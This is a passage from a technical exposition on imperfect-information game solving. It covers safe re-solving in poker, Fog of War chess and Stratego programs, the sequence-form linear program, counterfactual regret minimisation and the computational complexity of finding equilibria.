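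An alternative is to maximise the smallest improvement over all the opponent's private states. In this example, player 1 then picks heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4. This improves the payoff by 3/4 in both cases but guarantees only 1/4, while the optimal strategy, an even mix of heads and tails, would guarantee 1/2. Kubíček and colleagues instead make the opponent continue with at least a small probability in every private state. Forfeiting then lowers the payoff of the player who forfeits, so solutions no longer include it. This requirement is a weaker form of the idea behind sequential equilibrium. In standard test games, it reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases, compared with ordinary solutions of the re-solving game.

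Schmid reports a comparison of solving methods on about 2,000 situations in the last betting round of no-limit Texas hold'em, starting from the blueprint of Nyx, a strong 2014 program. Each method was scored by its smallest improvement over the blueprint across the opponent's hands, measured in chips, with 100 chips to the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Maximising this score directly gave an average of 101, while ordinary safe re-solving gave 9. So-called unsafe solving, which uses the blueprint's odds and no limits, gave −519, so the opponent typically earned much more than before with at least one hand.

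### DeepStack and Libratus

In *DeepStack* (2017), Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues used re-solving to play entire hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Earlier programs solved a simplified version with around $10^{14}$ decision points and translated real situations into it. In tests, opponents could win more than 3 big blinds per hand from four of these programs, four times as much as from a player who folds every hand.

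During play, DeepStack keeps only two lists, the probability of each hand it could hold and a limit on what the opponent can win with each possible hand. Whenever it has to act, it re-solves from these lists, makes one move and discards the solution. It updates the lists after its own moves and when new cards appear, but it need not update them after the opponent's moves, so it can respond to any bet size without rounding it to one it solved for in advance.

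Like a chess program, DeepStack looks only a few moves ahead and estimates the rest. A chess program's estimate is one number for each position, but DeepStack's neural network takes the size of the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and returns a value for every hand of each player. The team trained it on 10 million random situations after the fourth public card and 1 million after the third. Looking ahead at most four actions left no more than $10^{17}$ decision points, and considering only a few bet sizes reduced this to about $10^7$. One graphics card could solve the reduced game in under five seconds.

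The team proved that DeepStack's exploitability is less than $k_1\varepsilon+k_2/\sqrt T$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the network's error, $T$ is the number of steps the solver takes, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants of the game. The proof does not cover the version that played, because that version considered only a few bet sizes. That version still beat professional players in a study of 44,000 hands.

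Brown and Sandholm's (2017) program Libratus beat four top specialists in the same form of poker over 120,000 hands in 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, Communications of the ACM reported. Libratus followed a detailed blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, and sometimes earlier, it solved the rest of the hand in greater detail, and solved it again whenever the opponent made a bet outside its model. A third part filled in missing branches of the blueprint, using the opponents' actual bets to decide which ones mattered.

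Brown and Sandholm also loosened the limits by replacing upper bounds on the opponent's payoffs with estimates from the blueprint. They proved that if each estimate is off by at most $\Delta$, exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the best that re-solving could achieve. They also stopped protecting against hands that a sensible opponent would no longer hold. For example, an opponent should fold a two and a seven of different suits immediately, and a slightly higher payoff later on would not make that hand worth playing.

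### Fog of War chess

These poker methods start from the common-knowledge set, which contains all the positions that the players must consider together. Schmid illustrates it with a card game in which both players get aces, both get kings, both get queens, or the first gets a king and the second an ace. If the first player has a queen, both players know that both have queens, and they can ignore the other deals. If the first player has an ace, the second must have one too, but the second player thinks that the first may have a king. A first player with a king would in turn think that the second may have a king. The players must therefore consider all three deals without queens, even though the first player knows which one occurred.

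In two-player Texas hold'em, common-knowledge sets contain at most 1.6 million positions, few enough to store. They can be far larger in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that a player often has to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion, while the common-knowledge set can contain $10^{18}$. It is also unclear how to check efficiently whether two positions belong to the same set.

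Their program, Obscuro, never computes this set. It keeps a list of the positions that fit what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It combines these with the tree from its previous search, and removes a position if the player it controls knows that the opponent knows that this player has ruled the position out. It then alternates between solving the tree and extending it. The limits on the opponent's payoffs come from the previous search. If the program can meet all of these limits, it maximises the smallest improvement. Otherwise, it minimises the average violation.

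Obscuro evaluates the positions at the edge of its tree with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that analyzes them as if both players could see the whole board. These estimates are therefore face-up solutions, with the flaw described above. Obscuro can still bluff because it solves the tree leading up to those positions as a game of hidden information. In tests, a version with a crude evaluation based on material and visible squares lost heavily to the full program but scored 55% against the best earlier program.

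Obscuro scored 85.1% against that earlier program over 1,000 games and won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4, running on ordinary consumer hardware. These results do not prove that its strategy is safe in the worst case. Leaving out positions can make a strategy worse than the blueprint, and Zhang and Sandholm know of an example for an earlier version of their method. They think the risk is small in practice, partly because the blueprint comes only from the previous, shallower search, which leaves much to improve.

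### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's type only in battle. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so a program can't list all the positions that might be the real one. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stratego program called Ataraxos. One neural network learned to play by playing against itself, and another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.

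Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out its candidate moves up to 40 moves ahead, with the trained network playing both sides. It then raises the probabilities of the better moves a little, with a penalty for departing from what the trained network would do, and draws its move from the new probabilities instead of simply choosing the one with the best average result.

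The one-card game shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose player 2's current strategy is to call two times in three, but player 2 estimates the probability of High as 0.74 instead of 0.75. Without a penalty, player 2 would switch to always calling, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2. A common penalty is $\eta$ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. With $\eta=0.1$, player 2's calling probability rises only to about 0.75, and player 1 can earn at most about 0.37.

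In Ataraxos, search with a penalty for departing from the trained network's strategy raised the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. That gives an expected score of about two-thirds against the program without search. Search without the penalty lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that this search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents do not share.

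Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Its team estimates that DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind that did not search during play, cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train. In 2023 DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the world championship.

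The same design also produced the first program to beat top humans at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the trained network beat Niemeijer with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, the record was 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the network.

Training alone has also been enough to beat the strongest humans at Generals.io, a real-time strategy game where players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a network by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics cards (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

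### Longer searches with neural networks

Ataraxos makes only one small adjustment per move, so extra computing time helps it only up to a point. In August 2026, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm showed in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* how to continue training the network during play. They train the main network to play the position and a small temporary network to learn when the opponent would take the old payoff instead of continuing, without writing out the re-solving game.

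They also proved that a penalty of the kind used in Ataraxos still limits the damage when the training continues to the end, as long as the strategy it refers to stays fixed. If that strategy has exploitability $\varepsilon$, the penalty has weight $\eta$ and the largest payoff is $R$, the exploitability of the new strategy is at most

$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}.$$

This applies when the program solves the whole game. If it solves only one part, using assumed odds and setting no limits on the opponent's payoffs, exploitability in the whole game can rise further.

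In small games, where the team could compute exploitability exactly, every method improved weak blueprints, and safe re-solving improved them most. With the strongest blueprints, safe re-solving slightly increased exploitability in two of the three games, probably because of limited time and errors in the networks' estimates. In large games, the team could only compare the programs by playing them against each other. Programs with search won more than 80% of Battleship games against an opponent without it, while the single-step method from Ataraxos gained little there. The unsafe version, which assumes the opponent followed the blueprint, often did better than safe re-solving in these matches. However, the opponents were other trained networks that did not search for the weaknesses safe re-solving protects against.

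## The cost of solving a game whose tree is written out

Programs for poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess search during play because the complete trees of these games are too large to store. When a tree fits in memory, we can ask how the time needed to find optimal strategies grows with the size of the tree.

### One pass over an open game

Backward induction visits every position once and compares the values of its successors, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

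A computer can often skip part of the tree. In the one-card betting game with a Low card face up, player 1 gets −1 by folding. If player 1 bets, player 2 can call, which gives player 1 −2. Betting is therefore worse than folding, and the computer does not need to examine player 2's other reply. In this method, called alpha-beta pruning, the computer tracks what each player can already secure elsewhere in the tree and abandons a position as soon as that position can no longer change the result.

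To see how much this can save, suppose that the players alternate, every position offers $b$ moves and every game lasts $d$ moves. To prove that the value is $v$, we need one strategy that earns player 1 at least $v$ and another that lets player 2 hold player 1 to at most $v$. A strategy names a single move at its owner's positions, so the number of endings it can lead to multiplies by $b$ only when the opponent moves. The two strategies have exactly one ending in common, so together they lead to

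$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

endings. With 30 moves at each position and games of four moves, that is 1,799 endings out of 810,000. Alpha-beta pruning examines only this many if it always tries the best move first. Schmid describes the resulting strategy as a small certificate, because we can check it without looking at the rest of the tree.

The shortcut works only if each position has a value of its own. When player 2 cannot see the card, the computer cannot rule out betting with Low just because player 2 could call, since player 2 would then have to call against High as well.

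### Checking a strategy is still easy

Hidden information does not make it much harder to find out what a given strategy guarantees. We fix the strategy and compute the opponent's best response, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree if the opponent has perfect recall. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, credit this result to Koller and Megiddo.

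The method weights each ending by the probability that chance and the fixed strategy make all their moves leading to it. It then works back from the last information sets and picks the move with the best weighted total at each one. If player 1 plays the optimal strategy in the one-card game, High has weight 1/2 and Low has weight 1/6 after a bet, and calling and folding both earn player 2 a weighted total of $-\tfrac23$. The responding player's own earlier moves do not affect the comparison, because with perfect recall they are the same for every position in the set and so multiply all the totals by the same factor.

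What costs more is finding the best strategy among all the possible ones.

### The payoff matrix grows too fast

The proof of the minimax theorem turns a tree into a payoff matrix, which a linear program can solve. However, a player with $k$ information sets and two moves at each has $2^k$ pure strategies. *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, a set of lecture slides by von Stengel, mentions a simplified poker game with only 13 information sets and 8,192 strategies.

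Suppose the card in the one-card game comes from a full pack of 52, with the 26 red cards counting as High and the 26 black ones as Low. Player 1 then has 52 information sets and $2^{52}$ pure strategies, about 4.5 million billion. But the tree is small, with 105 positions before the endings (the deal, 52 where player 1 moves and 52 where player 2 moves) and 156 endings.

Some of a player's pure strategies differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out, and we can merge these. The count of 27 for the first player in Kuhn's poker is the number after merging. Merging does not reduce the number of strategies in the 52-card game, because chance alone decides which information set player 1 reaches. Von Stengel's slides describe a family of trees in which the number of merged strategies still grows exponentially with the square root of the tree's size.

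Behaviour strategies need only one probability per move, but the expected payoff is not linear in these probabilities when a player can move more than once, as the first player in Kuhn's poker can. A linear program therefore cannot maximise it.

### Sequences in place of plans

The sequence form solves this problem by using different variables. A sequence is the list, possibly empty, of moves that one player makes on the way to some point in the tree. With perfect recall, all positions in an information set $I$ follow the same sequence of the player's own moves, which we call $\sigma_I$. Every nonempty sequence is therefore some $\sigma_I$ followed by one move $a$ at $I$, so a player has one sequence for each move at each information set, plus the empty one. With 52 cards, player 1 has $2\cdot52+1=105$ sequences.

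The weight $x_\sigma$ of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that the player gives to its moves. These weights satisfy

$$x_\varnothing=1,\qquad \sum_a x_{\sigma_I a}=x_{\sigma_I}\ \text{ for every information set } I,\qquad x\ge 0.$$

Conversely, any numbers that satisfy these conditions come from a behaviour strategy. This strategy chooses $a$ at $I$ with probability $x_{\sigma_I a}/x_{\sigma_I}$, the same division as in Kuhn's theorem.

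The probability of an ending is the probability of the chance moves times the weights of the two players' sequences. Let $y_\tau$ be the weights of player 2's sequences, and let $a_{\sigma\tau}$ be the sum of the payoffs at the endings that $\sigma$ and $\tau$ lead to, each multiplied by its chance probability. The expected payoff is then

$$u(x,y)=\sum_\sigma\sum_\tau x_\sigma\,a_{\sigma\tau}\,y_\tau ,$$

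which is linear in $x$ and in $y$. It looks like the payoff of a matrix game, but the matrix has one row and one column per sequence. Most of its entries are zero, because most pairs of sequences do not lead to an ending. With 52 cards it has 105 rows, 3 columns and 156 nonzero entries.

### The linear program

To find the guarantee of $x$, we need player 2's best response, and linear inequalities can express the backward pass that computes it. Let $v_J$ be a number for each information set $J$ of player 2. It stands for the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to at the endings beyond $J$, with each payoff multiplied by its weight. Let $v_0$ be the same number for the whole game. Player 1 chooses $x$ and these numbers to make $v_0$ as large as possible. The program has one inequality for each sequence $\tau$ of player 2:

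$$v_{J(\tau)}\;\le\;\sum_\sigma x_\sigma a_{\sigma\tau}+\sum_{J'} v_{J'} .$$

Here $J(\tau)$ is the information set where player 2 makes the last move of $\tau$, or 0 if $\tau$ is empty. The second sum is over the information sets that player 2 can reach next after $\tau$.

In the one-card game, player 1's nonempty sequences are betting or folding with High ($x_{bH}$, $x_{fH}$) and with Low ($x_{bL}$, $x_{fL}$). Player 2's sequences are the empty one, calling and folding. Let $v_1$ belong to player 2's only information set. The three inequalities are

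$$v_0\le v_1-\tfrac12x_{fH}-\tfrac12x_{fL},\qquad v_1\le x_{bH}-x_{bL},\qquad v_1\le \tfrac12x_{bH}+\tfrac12x_{bL},$$

with $x_{bH}+x_{fH}=1$ and $x_{bL}+x_{fL}=1$. Betting more often with High loosens all three, so $x_{bH}=1$. The first inequality then becomes

$$v_0\le\min\!\big(\tfrac12(1-x_{bL}),\;x_{bL}\big),$$

which is highest at $x_{bL}=\tfrac13$. The value is 1/3, as before.

As with the payoff matrix, we can use player 2's optimal probabilities to prove that player 1 cannot do better. Multiplying the inequality for calling by 2/3 and the one for folding by 1/3, then adding both to the first inequality, gives $v_0\le\tfrac13$ for every strategy of player 1.

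*A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Ponssard, 1974) had already given a small linear program for games of this shape, in which chance picks one of $K$ cards, player 1 sees the card and picks one of $I$ moves, and player 2 sees the move and picks one of $J$ replies. The program has $K+IJ$ variables and $KI+I$ conditions, while the payoff matrix has $I^K$ rows and $J^I$ columns. With 52 cards and two moves each, the program has 56 variables and 106 conditions. It can use move probabilities as variables because each player moves only once.

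### Where the method came from

The Russian mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published the general method in 1962, building on Abraham Charnes's 1953 work on matrix games in which the players' probabilities must meet extra linear conditions. Von Stengel recounts in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999) that English-speaking researchers overlooked Romanovskii's paper for decades. Meanwhile, in 1972, Robert Wilson reduced the storage needed for the payoff matrix by keeping only the pure strategies that a calculation used.

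Koller and Megiddo rediscovered the idea in 1992. They used sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other, which gives a linear program with few variables but possibly exponentially many inequalities, one for each of the other player's pure strategies. The ellipsoid method, a technique for solving linear programs, can solve it without listing them all, because it only needs a way to find an inequality that a proposed solution violates. A best-response calculation finds one in a single pass over the tree. Von Stengel then used sequences for both players, which keeps both the variables and the inequalities few, so any standard solver can handle the program. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel presented this version in 1994.

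The size of this linear program is proportional to the size of the tree, and a computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time. It can therefore solve any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The problem is NP-hard if players lack perfect recall, and no fast method is known for games that are not zero-sum.

### Kuhn's poker

In Kuhn's game, each player stakes 1 and can bet 1 more, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, extended the game from three cards to $n$ cards. The first player has $3^n$ pure strategies and the second has $4^n$, but each player has only $4n+1$ sequences.

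| Cards in the pack | Positions in the tree, with endings | First player's pure strategies | Second player's pure strategies | Sequences per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 27 | 64 | 13 |
| 8 | 505 | 6,561 | 65,536 | 33 |
| 52 | 23,869 | about 6.5 × 10²⁴ | about 2.0 × 10³¹ | 209 |

Koller and Pfeffer compared the payoff matrix with the sequence form in their program GALA, using the same commercial solver for both. With the payoff matrix, the time rose so steeply that they could get results only for small games. With the sequence form, the solver needed less than ten seconds for the largest poker game they tried, and building the linear program took longer than solving it. In the optimal strategies for eight cards, the first player often bets with the lowest card as a bluff, never bets with the middle cards, and bets more often again with high ones.

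The value of the three-card game is −1/18 to the first player, and two strategies are enough to prove it. Number the cards 1 to 3. The first player can always pass at first. If the second player then bets, the first player can fold with 1, call with probability 1/3 with 2, and always call with 3. The table shows the first player's expected payoffs, summed over the two cards the first player may hold.

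| Second player's card | Second player passes | Second player bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −7/3 |

The second player's best choices give the first player 2, 0 and −7/3, which add up to −1/3. There are six equally likely deals, so the first player's guarantee is −1/18.

The second player can always bet or call with 3. With 2, they pass after a pass and call a bet one time in three. With 1, they fold to a bet and bluff one time in three after a pass. The table below shows the first player's payoffs against this strategy, summed over the second player's two possible cards.

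| First player's card | Bets | Passes, then folds to a bet | Passes, then calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 7/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 |

The first player's best choices earn −2, −2/3 and 7/3, which again add up to −1/3. The second player's strategy therefore limits the first player to an expected payoff of −1/18, and both strategies are optimal.

### Learning from regret

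A linear program gives exact answers, but it is hard to solve when the tree has billions of positions. Poker programs usually use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. It starts from any pair of strategies and improves them over many passes through the tree.

In each round $t$, CFR calculates a counterfactual value $v^t(I,a)$ for every move $a$ at every information set $I$. This is the expected payoff from making the move there, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to $I$. The player's own earlier probabilities do not count. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this lets the method keep learning at information sets that the player's current strategy rarely reaches. Let $v^t(I)$ be the average of these values under the current strategy. The regret for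 a move after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v^t(I,a)-v^t(I)\big],$$

the total amount the player would have gained by always making that move at $I$. In the next round, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its regret, and ignores moves with negative regret. If no regret is positive, any probabilities will do. This rule is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000.

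In the one-card game, suppose both players start by playing every move with probability 1/2. With Low, betting earns −1/2 on average and folding −1. Chance deals Low half the time, so the counterfactual values are −1/4 for betting and −1/2 for folding, and their average is −3/8. The regrets are +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for folding, so player 1 bets with every Low in round 2. Calling does better than folding for player 2 in round 1, so player 2 always calls in round 2. Betting with Low now has a counterfactual value of −1, against −1/2 for folding. The regret for folding rises by 1/2 to 3/8, and the regret for betting stays at 1/8. In round 3, player 1 bets with Low with probability $\tfrac18/(\tfrac18+\tfrac38)=\tfrac14$.

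### Why the average strategy converges

The average strategy over all rounds approaches the optimum, even though the strategies of single rounds may keep circling it. The first step in showing this is to bound the regret at one information set. Regret matching plays each move with probability proportional to its positive regret, and the changes in regret in one round average to zero under those probabilities. The sum of the squares of the positive regrets therefore increases by at most the sum of the squares of these changes. If there are $A$ moves whose values never differ by more than $\Delta$, this increase is at most $A\Delta^2$ per round, so after $T$ rounds no regret exceeds $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$.

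Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. If the two players have $N$ information sets between them, their total regrets add up to at most $N\Delta\sqrt{AT}$.

The last step connects regret with guarantees. Player 1's total regret is what the best fixed strategy would have earned against all of player 2's strategies so far, minus what player 1 did earn. Player 2's regret has the same form with the payoffs reversed. When we add the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. If we divide what remains by $T$, we get the ceiling of player 2's average strategy minus the guarantee of player 1's. This gap is therefore at most

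$$\frac{N\Delta\sqrt A}{\sqrt T}.$$

The value of the game lies between the guarantee and the ceiling, so each average strategy falls short of optimal by at most the gap between them. These averages are mixtures of complete strategies, so a program has to average the sequence weights, not the probabilities of single moves.

For the one-card game, an analysis of the three information sets shows that the gap after $T$ rounds is at most $4/\sqrt T$, so 160,000 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. The method usually needs far fewer. It stores two numbers per move, one for the regret and one for the average, and passes over the tree once per round.

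In 2014 Oskari Tammelin introduced CFR+, a small change to CFR that makes it much faster in practice. CFR+ resets any negative regret to zero after every round, so a player can return to a move that did badly as soon as it starts to do well. In the example above, the regret for folding with Low would be 0 after round 1 and 1/2 after round 2, and player 1 would bet with Low one time in five in round 3.

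A year later, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Tammelin used CFR+ to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The game has about $3\times10^{14}$ information sets, and the calculation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against the final strategy, too little to detect in a lifetime of play. This was the first time anyone had solved a nontrivial game of hidden information that people play competitively.

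### Faster convergence in 2025 and 2026

Since the early 2000s, researchers have known other methods whose error after $T$ rounds is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. With the faster rate, guaranteeing ten times the precision takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. Regret matching nevertheless did better on large games, partly because it has no settings to tune and makes the same choices whether we count payoffs in cents or dollars.

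*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) combines these advantages. It starts from predictive regret matching, which estimates the next round's payoffs and adjusts the strategy to them in advance. That method does best on most test games apart from poker, but on one game with three moves per player its error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The paper traces this to the length of the vector of regrets. The longer the vector, the less one round changes the strategy. In the predictive version the vector can shrink, so the strategy starts to change sharply between rounds and the opponent's predictions fail. The paper shifts the predicted regrets so that the length never decreases, and proves that the error of the average strategies then falls in proportion to $1/T$ in every matrix game.

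For game trees, they proved the same rate if the game has an equilibrium in which neither player's own moves rule out any of that player's information sets. The one-card game meets this condition because each player moves only once. Kuhn's poker also meets it because the first player has an optimal strategy that always passes at first and so can reach every later decision. In their experiments, the new method matched or beat the predictive version.

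A program that relies on its average strategy must store a second table to compute it. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) studied when the latest strategy converges without averaging. They proved that, close to an equilibrium, the error of a method much like that of Zhang and colleagues shrinks by a constant factor of at most $\sqrt2$ per round. The proof requires that every move outside the equilibrium be strictly worse than those in it, and that the method's step size settle below a certain limit. The predicted rates matched the measured ones in 240 random games. The proof covers only matrix games, so whether CFR has such a rate on trees remains open.

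Most solvers also update the players in turn, so player 2 responds to player 1's newest strategy instead of the previous one. This often makes CFR 10 to 100 times faster, and there is still little theory to explain why. A common explanation is that the newer information works like a good prediction. Li and Huang tested this in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) by giving player 2 the same new information in two ways. One version added it to the stored regrets, as ordinary alternation does, and the other used it once as a prediction and then discarded it. In a family of two-by-two games, the second version left a gap 5 to 154 times as large as the first. Three other explanations also failed on a wider set of 47 matrix games and three small card and dice games. Other solvers from 2026 run in parallel or in real time, and some use language models to write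 the simplified games they solve.

### The best guarantee without randomising

Some players cannot or do not want to randomise, so they need a pure strategy. Li and colleagues mention safety-critical systems that must be predictable, and plans that require buying equipment in advance. Whether the best pure strategy is easier to find than the best mixed one depends on whether the game has chance moves.

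Without chance moves, it takes time proportional to the size of the tree if the player has perfect recall, as Hansen and colleagues showed. Backward induction still works with one change. At an information set $I$ of the player, the number is

$$\max_a\,\min_{h\in I}\,(\text{number on the position after } a \text{ at } h).$$

The player picks a move and assumes they are at the worst position in the set for that move. This is correct because the positions in the set differ only in the opponent's moves, and an opponent who knows the player's plan can steer towards the worst one. In rock-paper-scissors, each move loses at some position in the set, so the method correctly finds that a pure strategy can guarantee only −1. The opponent's own lack of information makes no difference, because the opponent can work out the entire course of the game in advance when the player uses a pure strategy and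 there are no chance moves.

This reasoning fails when a game has chance moves, because they are random rather than chosen to reach the worst position. Under the formula, player 2 in the one-card game assumes that every bet means High, so folding looks best and the guarantee comes out as −1. But player 2 can guarantee −1/2 with the pure strategy of always calling.

Finding a pure maximin strategy is NP-hard in games with hidden information and chance moves, a result that Hansen and colleagues credit to Blair and colleagues. In one such game, chance picks a number from a list of whole numbers, such as 5, 4, 3 and 2, with probability proportional to its size. Player 1 sees the number and puts it in the left or the right pile. Player 2 sees neither the number nor the pile and guesses left or right, and player 1 wins 1 if the guess is wrong. A pure strategy of player 1 divides the list into two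 piles, and player 2's best response is to guess the heavier one. Player 1 can therefore guarantee 1/2 with a pure strategy exactly when the list can be divided into two piles with equal sums, as with 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard NP-hard problem, so finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard too. If player 1 may randomise, no equal division is needed, since tossing a coin for every number guarantees 1/2.

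In this game, player 1 sees everything, but some information is hidden from player 2. Li and colleagues show that with chance moves the problem is already NP-complete when information is hidden from either player, provided both have perfect recall. It is in NP because one best-response calculation is enough to check a proposed strategy. If the opponent is a team whose members cannot share what they know, even this check becomes hard, and the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

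### Equilibria when interests are not opposed

With open information, backward induction also finds a Nash equilibrium when the players' interests are not opposed. At each position, the player to move picks the successor with their highest payoff, and we record the payoffs of all players. This still takes one pass over the tree, for any number of players.

With hidden information, no fast method is known for finding an equilibrium, even for two players. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game given by payoff matrices is PPAD-complete. We can write any matrix game as a tree with one ending per cell, so, as Hansen and colleagues point out, the problem is PPAD-hard even for trees without chance moves.

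PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists and the difficulty is finding it. Imagine a network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given a point where a path starts, the problem is to find an end point, which must exist because the path has to end somewhere. The network may have exponentially many points, and all we have is a quick way to find the neighbours of a given point, so following the path step by step may take exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class translates into it. Such a problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, since NP-hardness usually comes from having to decide whether a solution exists.

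Equilibria fit this description because of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. In von Stengel's account, it starts from an artificial point at which neither player has chosen anything. It then brings in one pure strategy and follows a path on which each player's strategy keeps responding to the other's, until it reaches an equilibrium. In Chicken, if we bring in "player 1 stops", player 2's best response is to go, and player 1's best response to that is to stop, so the path ends there. If we bring in "player 1 goes", we reach the equilibrium with the roles reversed.

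The ends of the paths are the equilibria and the artificial point. Each path has two ends, so their total is even and the number of equilibria is odd, except in special cases. Chicken has three equilibria, and the one in which both drivers randomise is not on any path from the artificial point, so the algorithm cannot find it by starting there.

The sequence form also helps in these games by turning the search for an equilibrium into a system of linear conditions, plus the requirement that in certain pairs of variables at least one must be zero. The system grows only in proportion to the tree, which avoids the exponential size of the payoff matrix. Lemke's 1965 method finds a solution by following a path, but the path can be exponentially long.

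Finding a particular kind of equilibrium is harder still. According to Li and colleagues, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-complete. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is easy to decide, for example, whether some equilibrium gives player 1 at least a certain payoff, because every equilibrium gives player 1 the value of the game, which can be found with one linear program.

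## The cost of solving a game given only by its rules

The rules of chess or poker fill a few pages, but the game trees are too large to write out. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree can therefore be far too slow relative to the length of the rules. Suppose a game has $n$ moves, each a choice of 0 or 1, and a short formula determines who wins. The length of the rules grows in proportion to $n$, while the tree has $2^n$ endings.

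To describe how solving time grows, we need a family of games of different sizes, such as chess on an $n$ by $n$ board. The results below apply to such families and do not give the time needed to solve ordinary chess, which has one fixed tree.

Li and colleagues treat the rules as a set of small programs that compute who moves in a given position, which moves are legal, what the payoffs are when the game ends, and whether a player can tell two positions apart. The paper also defines a much narrower format, in which the players and chance set the variables of a logical formula. The results are the same for both formats, so the exact format of the rules matters little.

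### PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXP

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. An example is deciding which player can force a win when two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other false.

EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in chess on an $n$ by $n$ board.

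NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. One example is deciding whether copies of some given square tiles with coloured edges can cover a grid of $2^n$ by $2^n$ cells so that touching edges match, the border has a given colour and a given tile lies in the corner. The input lists only the tiles and $n$, but a solution must fill $4^n$ cells.

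PSPACE lies within EXPTIME, because a computer with polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible states and would loop forever if it repeated one. EXPTIME lies within NEXP, because a computer that can solve a problem in exponential time does not need a proposed solution.

### Open games need only one line of play in memory

If an open game lasts polynomially many moves, a computer can carry out backward induction without storing the tree, though the search still takes exponential time. It follows one line of play to its end, records the payoff, steps back one move and tries the next. At each position on the current line it keeps only the best value so far, or a running average at a chance move. Once it has tried every move at a position, it passes the value back to the previous position and erases everything below. With 30 moves at each position and games of 100 moves, the tree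 has about $5\times10^{147}$ endings, but the computer stores at most about 100 positions at a time.

Deciding who wins an open game can be PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) gives generalised geography as an example. Two players take turns moving a marker along the arrows of a network, using each arrow at most once, and the first player who cannot move loses.

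The complexity class stays the same under many changes to the game. Christos Papadimitriou showed that replacing one player with coin tosses makes the problem no easier. Approximate answers can be just as hard to find. In a version of the formula game where the opponent sets variables at random, it is PSPACE-hard to distinguish formulas the player can satisfy with certainty from those the player can satisfy only with a tiny probability.

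### Why hidden information breaks this search

The search can erase a finished branch because nothing outside it affects the best moves inside it. This is no longer true in the one-card betting game when the card is hidden, because player 2 has to choose a single calling probability for both High and Low.

In larger games, an information set can contain exponentially many positions, scattered through the tree. Their probabilities and the best choices depend on moves that both players make elsewhere. One can write out the whole tree and solve it with the sequence form, but this takes exponential time and, unlike searching an open game, exponential memory.

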